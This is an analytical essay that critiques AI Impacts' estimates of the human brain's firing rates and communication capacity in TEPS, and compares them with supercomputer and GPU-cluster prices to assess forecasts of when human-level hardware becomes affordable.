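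White matter is a better explanation. Lennie multiplied the cortex's surface area by its thickness, which gives the volume of the grey matter alone. On BioNumbers, *Volume of the neocortex* lists a nearly identical 489 cubic centimetres, from a 1997 study by Pakkenberg and Gundersen, and *Volume of White matter in neocortex* lists another 451 from the same study. Together they make 940, close to Stephan's figure. The percentages also fit. *Evolution of the human brain* gives the human cortex about 80% of the brain's volume with white matter and 50% without. It is almost certain, then, that Stephan's neocortex includes white matter and Lennie's energy figure leaves it out.

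If Lennie's figure for the cortex is used in both places, the neocortex's share of brain volume falls from 80% to 38%. The estimate for the whole brain then falls from 0.29 to 0.14 Hz, and the high case from 1.82 to 0.86 Hz. The correction also changes direction, because on matching figures the neocortex uses slightly more energy per cubic centimetre than the brain's average, rather than less. This implies that the rest of the brain fires more slowly than the neocortex, whereas AI Impacts' figures imply that it fires faster.

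Even with the volumes corrected, the method is unsound because its main assumption, that energy use is proportional to firing rate, contradicts Lennie's own energy budget. In that budget, only 13% of the cortex's energy goes on spikes, and Lennie calculates that firing ten times as often would only a little more than double the cortex's consumption. Two regions could therefore use the same energy per gram and fire at very different rates.

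AI Impacts' estimate is for "an average neuron", but its formula weights each region by volume. This makes the average mostly about the cortex, although most neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. According to Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum.

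Nobody seems to have a firm figure for how often human granule cells fire. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used measured rates for the other cells of the rat cerebellum but had to estimate 3 Hz for granule cells. If that held for humans, and every neuron outside the cerebellum fired at 0.16 Hz, the average over the brain's 86 billion neurons would be 2.4 Hz, above the top of AI Impacts' range. If the cerebellum's neurons instead fired at 0.1 Hz, the average would be about 0.1 Hz. Energy use does little to narrow this down, because spikes in such small cells take little energy. In Howarth and colleagues' model, doubling the granule cells' rate to 6 Hz raises the energy the cerebellar cortex uses for signalling by only 17%.

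### Electrodes and silent neurons

The animal recordings give much higher rates than the energy budget implies. AI Impacts took most of them from a 1997 study by Baddeley and colleagues. In anaesthetised cats, neurons in the primary visual cortex averaged 4.0 Hz when the cats were shown a film of natural scenes and 2.5 Hz with random visual noise. An earlier study found 8.9 Hz in cats without anaesthetic. In awake macaques, neurons in a visual area of the temporal lobe averaged 18 Hz during the film and 14 Hz with a blank screen.

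AI Impacts summarised these results as 3–18 Hz, then divided by ten to get 0.3–1.8 Hz, because electrodes miss quiet cells. If 90% of neurons fire so rarely that an experimenter never notices them, the average over all neurons is about a tenth of the average over recorded ones. The study also included only cells that responded to visual stimuli, which excluded more quiet cells.

The figure of 90% comes from Shoham and colleagues, whose review *How silent is the brain* (2006) compiled experiments on several brain regions. Most of these suggested that more than 90% of neurons were too quiet to detect easily. The review also estimated a silent fraction of at least 90% from the distance at which an electrode can detect a spike. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains why this is plausible. For decades, experimenters pushed a single metal electrode slowly through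 the cortex until they found a cell that fired vigorously. Hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the electrode's tip, close enough to detect, so if most of them fired often, experimenters would not have needed to search. AI Impacts also cited recordings from rat cortex by Kerr and colleagues, in which single neurons fired spontaneously less than 0.1 times per second.

This kind of selection still happens. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* uses recordings from the frontal cortex of two patients and excludes a third patient's recording because it contained very little spiking. This makes sense for a study of electrode spacing, but averaging firing rates over the remaining data would give too high a number.

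So there is good evidence of a bias, but much less for a factor of exactly ten. Shoham and colleagues warned that the silent share may vary widely between brain regions and experimental preparations, and they named cell types that are not silent, including the cerebellum's Purkinje cells. In *Silent Neurons*, Neuroskeptic (2019) found the case for a stronger claim, that most neurons never fire, unconvincing. AI Impacts' correction requires only that the quiet neurons fire too rarely to add much to the total.

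Whether the recordings agree with the energy budget depends on the size of the correction. Dividing by three instead of ten would give 1–6 Hz, mostly above AI Impacts' range. The energy limits are a reason to use a large correction, because a human cortex could not sustain anything like 14–18 Hz across all its neurons. But choosing the correction this way means the recordings no longer provide independent support for the energy estimate. Monkeys may also be a poor guide to human firing rates. Lennie notes that a gram of monkey cortex uses about 1.5 times as much glucose as a gram of human cortex, and a gram of rat cortex three times as much, which suggests that fewer neurons are active at once in humans.

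AI Impacts also checked its range against an upper limit on firing rates. After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for 1 to 2 milliseconds, and for 3 to 4 milliseconds it needs an unusually strong stimulus to do so. This limits most neurons to between 250 and 1,000 Hz. If only a tenth of neurons fire much at all, the average can hardly exceed 100 Hz. The argument is sound but adds little, since 100 Hz is fifty times the top of AI Impacts' range and far above what the brain's energy supply allows.

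### Cheaper spikes and human recordings

Physiologists have since found that spikes use less energy than Lennie assumed in 2003. In the squid's giant axon, sodium flows in while potassium is already flowing out, so the two currents partly cancel and the cell must admit four times the theoretical minimum of sodium. Attwell and Laughlin applied this factor of four to mammals, and Lennie's figures included it. Later experiments showed that mammalian neurons admit much less excess sodium, and Howarth and colleagues replaced 4 with 1.24 for cortical cells. In rodents, this reduces the energy used for the electrical pulse itself from 3.8 × 10⁸ ATP to about 1.2 × 10⁸, the figure in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*.

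The correction changes Lennie's result surprisingly little, because more than half of the energy for a spike is used at the synapses, where the correction doesn't apply. With the new factor, the pumps use about 1.5 × 10⁹ ATP per human spike instead of 2.2 × 10⁹, and the average rate rises from 0.16 to 0.22 Hz. (Howarth and colleagues use 4 Hz for the cortex, but that is an assumption carried over from the earlier rodent budget.) *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* also says that earlier budgets overstated the energy used by the pulse, but that they may have understated the energy used to recycle the small packets of signalling chemical at the synapse.

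The number of synapses matters more. Lennie's figure of 17,500 per neuron implies 3.3 × 10¹⁴ in the neocortex, while AI Impacts' count was 1.4 × 10¹⁴, or 7,000 per neuron. AI Impacts' TEPS estimate therefore combines its synapse count with a firing rate that Lennie derived from more than twice as many synapses. The reconstructed cubic millimetre of human cortex supports the lower count, since its synapse density was less than a quarter of the one Lennie used. With 7,000 synapses per neuron and the lower-energy pulse, each spike uses about 0.8 × 10⁹ ATP and the firing rate is roughly 0.4 Hz. If the pumps also use 60% of the energy, the rate is about 0.8 Hz.

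There are now enough recordings from people to compare with these figures. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* pooled 1,854 units from volunteers with electrodes deep in the brain, who navigated a virtual environment during memory tasks. The median rate was 2.0 Hz overall, 1.5 Hz in the amygdala and 3.4 Hz in part of the temporal cortex. The rates were roughly log-normally distributed, so a few very active cells pulled the mean well above the median. Judging by the spread in each region, the means were about 4 to 8 Hz.

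Like the animal data, these are rates for the cells that the electrodes could detect. Some of the units also combine spikes from several neurons that the researchers could not tell apart, which inflates the rate per neuron. Dividing by ten, as AI Impacts did, gives 0.4 to 0.8 Hz, well inside its range. Without a correction, the recordings would suggest an average several times higher than the top of that range. Estimating the average from human data therefore still requires knowing how many neurons are silent.

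Other estimates are also low. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* puts the average for the whole brain at about 1 Hz, assuming that more than half of the brain's power goes into generating spikes. Carlsmith found that the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz, but he considered AI Impacts' range reasonable and adopted 0.1 to 1 Hz, giving most weight to the energy estimates. He noted that an average of 10 Hz would require Lennie's estimate to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. His agreement with AI Impacts is not independent evidence, because he also relied on Lennie.

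The estimate of 0.1–2 Hz still holds for the neocortex, and the revised energy budget makes rates below 1 Hz more likely than rates above it. The estimate has much weaker support as an average over all the brain's neurons, because that average depends almost entirely on granule cells. This weakness has little effect on the estimate of the brain's TEPS, because most synapses are probably in the neocortex.

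## From brain figures to the price of hardware

### Measuring messages instead of calculations

The TEPS benchmark times a computer as it searches a large random graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The program starts from each of 64 randomly chosen nodes and visits its neighbours, then their neighbours, until it has found every node it can reach. This involves almost no arithmetic. The computer spends its time fetching data from memory or passing messages between processors, so the score measures how fast it moves information. Graph 500, a ranking of computers by this score, began in 2010.

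AI Impacts preferred this measure partly because communication tends to limit large computers. As a machine grows, the number of connections needed for fast communication between its processors grows faster than the number of processors. The brain is also large, and it devotes a lot of mass and energy to its wiring, which evolution would probably have put to other uses if communication had needed few resources or been unimportant. The figure behind this argument is weak. AI Impacts estimated from Lennie's energy budget that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to communication. In that budget, spikes use 13% of the cortex's energy, about a third of it along the axons, which makes only 4%. The rest depends on a suspicion that resting axons also use a good deal.

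If developers design specialised chips that do AI calculations far faster than ordinary ones, a forecast based on the price of ordinary FLOPS will give a date that is too late. AI Impacts expected specialised hardware to speed up communication much less, but had not investigated this.

### The brain's score

Because a spike goes to all of a neuron's synapses, AI Impacts multiplied its synapse count by the average firing rate:

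1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The top of this range is 36 times the bottom. The firing rate accounts for a factor of 20 and the synapse count for a factor of less than two, so a more precise synapse count would barely narrow the range. However, if nearly all synapses are in the neocortex, as seems likely, the total is closer to 1.4 × 10¹⁴, which would lower the range to 0.14–2.8 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

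The calculation treats a spike arriving at a synapse as equivalent to a computer following one edge. A spike could carry more information than that, because its exact timing may matter. One AI Impacts author expected this to make less than a twofold difference, since doubling the number of moments at which a neuron can fire adds only one bit. The calculation also overstates the brain's TEPS, because AI Impacts counted a synapse as traversed when it transmits a signal, and many spikes fail to get across. At the 50% failure rate in Lennie's budget, the brain's TEPS would be half as high.

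The estimate also uses the average firing rate of neurons as the average rate for synapses. If neurons that fire more often have more synapses, the true figure is higher. AI Impacts had no data on this, and the error could be large because a small share of neurons seem to send most of the spikes.

The brain's graph also differs in shape from the benchmark's. The largest benchmark graph in 2014 had 2.2 × 10¹² nodes with 32 links each on average, while the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts argued that the number of nodes hardly matters compared with the number of edges and how often the machine follows them, because ten connected nodes with ten links each are much like one node with ninety. The brain's graph has five to nine times as many edges as the benchmark's 35 trillion. AI Impacts expected the cost per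 edge to rise with the logarithm of the number of edges, which would add only 5 to 7%, provided the machine has enough memory to hold the graph. The brain's graph may even be easier to traverse, since many of its connections are local and the benchmark's are random.

Programs on the Graph 500 list can take shortcuts, a problem that AI Impacts did not discuss. Several entries use direction-optimising search, which avoids checking many of the edges that lead to nodes already found, although the score still counts those edges. A simulated brain has to deliver every spike, so it would probably run more slowly than one would expect from such a score.

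### What a brain cost in 2015

The fastest computer on the November 2014 list was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 23,751 GTEPS, or about 2.4 × 10¹³ TEPS. The brain's range runs from three-quarters of that to 27 times as much. In the blog post announcing the result, Grace rounded this to between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer. A headline credited to IEEE, the engineering association, gave only the top of the range: "Human Brain 30 Times Faster than Best Supercomputers". "Faster" is also misleading, since a typical neuron fires about once a second or less, and the brain's high score comes from the number of its connections.

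To price a GTEPS, AI Impacts took the purchase prices of the top machines, spread them over five years and added electricity at a cheap industrial rate of five cents per kilowatt-hour. Sequoia cost $250 million, or $5,704 an hour, plus $395 an hour for electricity. Dividing the hourly total by Sequoia's score in GTEPS gives $0.26 per GTEPS-hour.

Another machine, Mira, seemed to cost only $0.09 per GTEPS-hour, but its $50 million price was an advance estimate from an unknown source. The buyers drew on a $180 million grant, and if they spent most of it on Mira, it cost more per GTEPS-hour than Sequoia. An iPad 3 cost $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, the same as Sequoia, so buying in bulk apparently made little difference. AI Impacts left out the cost of staff, buildings and software. It found one presentation that put the total cost of a large supercomputer at more than five times the hardware price,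 but thought this figure was too high and didn't apply to running AI.

At $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* puts the purchase price at $200 million to $7 billion. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the hourly cost would fall to $100 after 6.7 to 12.9 years, between about 2022 and 2028. AI Impacts gave the wait as seven to thirteen years in one place and seven to fourteen in another, and called it highly uncertain.

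The four-year rule came from the price of FLOPS because Graph 500 was too new to show a reliable trend. Its top score had risen about 3,000-fold in two years, mostly because people were testing existing machines for the first time and writing better programs for them, and had then stopped rising. AI Impacts found that the leading machines all delivered 1 to 2 GTEPS per trillion FLOPS (TFLOPS), and assumed that the two would keep getting cheaper together.

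Storage added little to the total cost. At $30 a terabyte, 10 to 100 terabytes cost $300 to $3,000, or at most seven cents an hour. AI Impacts estimated this as between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth of the cost of the brain's TEPS. That price is for slow storage such as disks, but a running simulation needs each synapse's strength in fast memory when a spike arrives. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

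### From TEPS to a 30% chance

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* later converted the TEPS estimate into FLOPS. It calculates that a brain with the same ratio of FLOPS to TEPS as a supercomputer would perform 0.9–33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. The text gives the ratio as 1.7 GTEPS per TFLOPS, the average of eight machines, but the calculation uses the median, 1.9. The slip changes the result by only about 12%.

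The ratio is a bigger problem. A machine with 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS can do about 530 floating-point operations in the time it takes to follow one edge. The conversion therefore counts every spike at every synapse as 530 operations, a number that comes from how engineers balanced supercomputers around 2012 and has no connection with what synapses do. AI Impacts acknowledged that it had not investigated whether brains and computers have similar ratios. The ratio also varies among computers. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which began work in 2020, has about 0.5 GTEPS per TFLOPS, according to figures from Carlsmith and Graph 500. Using Fugaku's ratio would make the estimate of the brain's FLOPS nearly four times as high.

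The converted range became the basis of a forecast in AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), which works as follows:

1. The brain performs 1–34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS.
2. A worker paid $100 an hour, day and night for three years, costs $2.6 million. Hardware is competitive if that sum buys a brain's worth of it, which requires 0.4–13 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar.
3. Cheap hardware in 2017 supplied 0.3–30 × 10⁹ FLOPS per dollar.
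4. Performance per dollar grows by 16 to 78% a year. The higher rate is the old tenfold improvement every four years, and the lower is tenfold every 16 years, the slow end of the recent trend.

Combining the extreme estimates puts the arrival of human-level hardware anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. AI Impacts also ran the calculation twice with full probability distributions, the second time using a much wider set of estimates for the brain. These gave a 20 to 40% chance that the hardware had already arrived. AI Impacts settled on 30%, with a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040 and a 25% chance that it would arrive later, but said it was not confident in the numbers.

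This result is hard to reconcile with the prices of 2015. At the favourable end of the 2017 calculation, a brain costs about $13 an hour. The cheapest brain in the TEPS estimate cost $4,700 an hour, and two years on the expected trend would have reduced that only to about $1,500. The gap arises because AI Impacts took its ratio of TEPS to FLOPS from supercomputers and then priced the FLOPS on cheap hardware. Sequoia supplied roughly 7 × 10⁷ FLOPS per dollar, and the cheap hardware of 2017 supplied about 4 to 400 times as many. The lower price applies only if cheap hardware communicates as well per FLOPS as a supercomputer does. AI Impacts had some evidence that it might, since a single graphics chip scored about 1 GTEPS per TFLOPS. But in a machine with the capacity of a brain, each chip would have to exchange messages with thousands of others, which a chip working alone does not. The 30%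 figure therefore largely leaves out the limit on communication that was the reason for using TEPS.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In his 2020 report, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. AI Impacts' converted range starts at nine times 10¹⁵. The two estimates are of slightly different quantities, since a computer may be able to do what a brain does with less computing than the brain itself uses.

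Carlsmith included communication as one of his four methods, but he discussed it only briefly, mainly to prompt further work. He wrote that he had not vetted the estimates it produces. His main method nevertheless relies on nearly the same multiplication as the TEPS estimate. He multiplied the number of synapses by firing rates to get 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second, then allowed 1 to 100 floating-point operations for each, which gives most of the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS that he found plausible. He based the operations per spike on an estimate of what it takes to model a synapse, whereas AI Impacts' figure of 530 is a by-product of supercomputer design.

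Besides adopting AI Impacts' firing rates, he used its framework for how better software can make up for weaker hardware. He also thanked AI Impacts for unpublished research on comparing brains with computers, and Grace for comments. Where he and AI Impacts agree, then, they are partly relying on the same evidence.

On Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOPS, human-level hardware was already cheap. He priced a V100, a chip then common in AI work, at about $10,000 for 10¹⁴ FLOPS. Ten of them reach 10¹⁵ for $100,000, or about $4 an hour over three years. He warned against drawing this conclusion from his results, because he had assumed that memory and communication would keep up with the calculations, and a real machine has to provide both. His figures also exclude training. One image classifier took about a billion times as many operations to train as it uses to classify a picture.

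### The forecast and newer machines

In November 2025, NVIDIA announced a score of 410 trillion TEPS, or 4.1 × 10¹⁴, from 8,192 of its H100 chips in a Dallas data centre run by the cloud company CoreWeave. The run took first place on that month's Graph 500 list, the 31st. RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) confirms that Fugaku, the previous leader, fell to second. The chips searched a graph of 2.2 trillion nodes, the same size as Sequoia's in 2014, but 17 times as fast.

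This puts the Dallas cluster at between two-thirds and 23 times the brain's TEPS, and above the brain's whole estimated range if nearly all synapses are in the neocortex. The cluster also seems to have enough memory. Storing one byte per synapse would take 180 to 320 terabytes, and an earlier Graph 500 entry for what appears to be the same cluster lists about 2,700 gigabytes per node, which would give the thousand or so nodes in the record run about 2,750 terabytes. NVIDIA describes TEPS as a measure of how fast a system can "think", and by that standard the cluster may already think faster than a person, though the record run only searched a graph. The score shows that hardware can carry messages at something like the brain's rate, but not that anyone has software that would make those messages useful.

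NVIDIA did not give a price for the run. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, an assumed round figure, the cluster costs about $20,500 an hour. A GTEPS-hour then costs $0.05, and hardware that matches the brain's estimated TEPS costs $900 to $32,000 an hour.

| Machine | GTEPS | Cost per GTEPS-hour | Cost of a brain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer (price and electricity) | 19,585 | $1.20 | $22,000–$770,000 |
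| Sequoia (price and electricity) | 23,751 | $0.26 | $4,700–$170,000 |
| Fugaku (price only) | 204,068 | $0.11 | $2,000–$72,000 |
| 8,192 H100 chips (assumed rent) | 410,000 | $0.05 | $900–$32,000 |

The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed rent. An H100 would have to rent for 28 cents an hour for even the cheapest brain to cost $100 an hour. If prices had fallen tenfold every four years since 2015, a GTEPS-hour would have cost about $0.0006 by November 2025. To match that price, an H100 would have to rent for three cents an hour.

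Rent makes the new machine look worse than it should, because it covers buildings, staff, idle hours and the owner's profit, none of which AI Impacts included for Sequoia. At the full rent, the price of a GTEPS-hour has fallen fivefold in ten and a half years, but the drop is about tenfold if owning the cluster costs half as much as renting it.

Fugaku can be compared with earlier supercomputers without using rental prices. Carlsmith gives its budget as about $1 billion, including some development of the technology. Japan's earlier K computer, also made by Fujitsu, cost slightly more than $1 billion, according to AI Impacts. For about the same money, Fugaku scored ten times as high, seven to nine years later. Sequoia was much better value than the K computer, and each TEPS on Fugaku cost only a little less than half as much as on Sequoia. In all these comparisons, prices fell much more slowly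 than tenfold every four years. The rate was closer to the tenfold every 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts reported for hardware in general in its 2017 forecast.

Some of the improvement also came from software. On the earlier Graph 500 list, the Dallas cluster scored 127 trillion TEPS with 512 nodes. The November run used about twice as many nodes and scored more than three times as high, so each node was about 60% faster with the same kind of chip. NVIDIA credits a new way for the chips to send messages to one another without going through the machines' ordinary processors. Further software improvements could lower the price of a GTEPS even if hardware prices stayed the same.

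The Dallas cluster may not be the cheapest source of TEPS either. The same Graph 500 list includes a machine at Hunan University in China that scored 1,845 GTEPS on 83 watts. Ten of these would match the bottom of the brain's range. But the machine searched a graph with about a billion edges, less than a hundred-thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. A graph that small fits inside one computer, so the search avoids most of the long-distance traffic that led AI Impacts to choose TEPS.

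AI Impacts expected the price to reach $100 an hour within a period that ends in 2028 or 2029. To meet that date at the assumed rent, the price of the cheapest brain would have to fall by a factor of nine within about three years of the Dallas run, and the price of the most expensive by a factor of 320.
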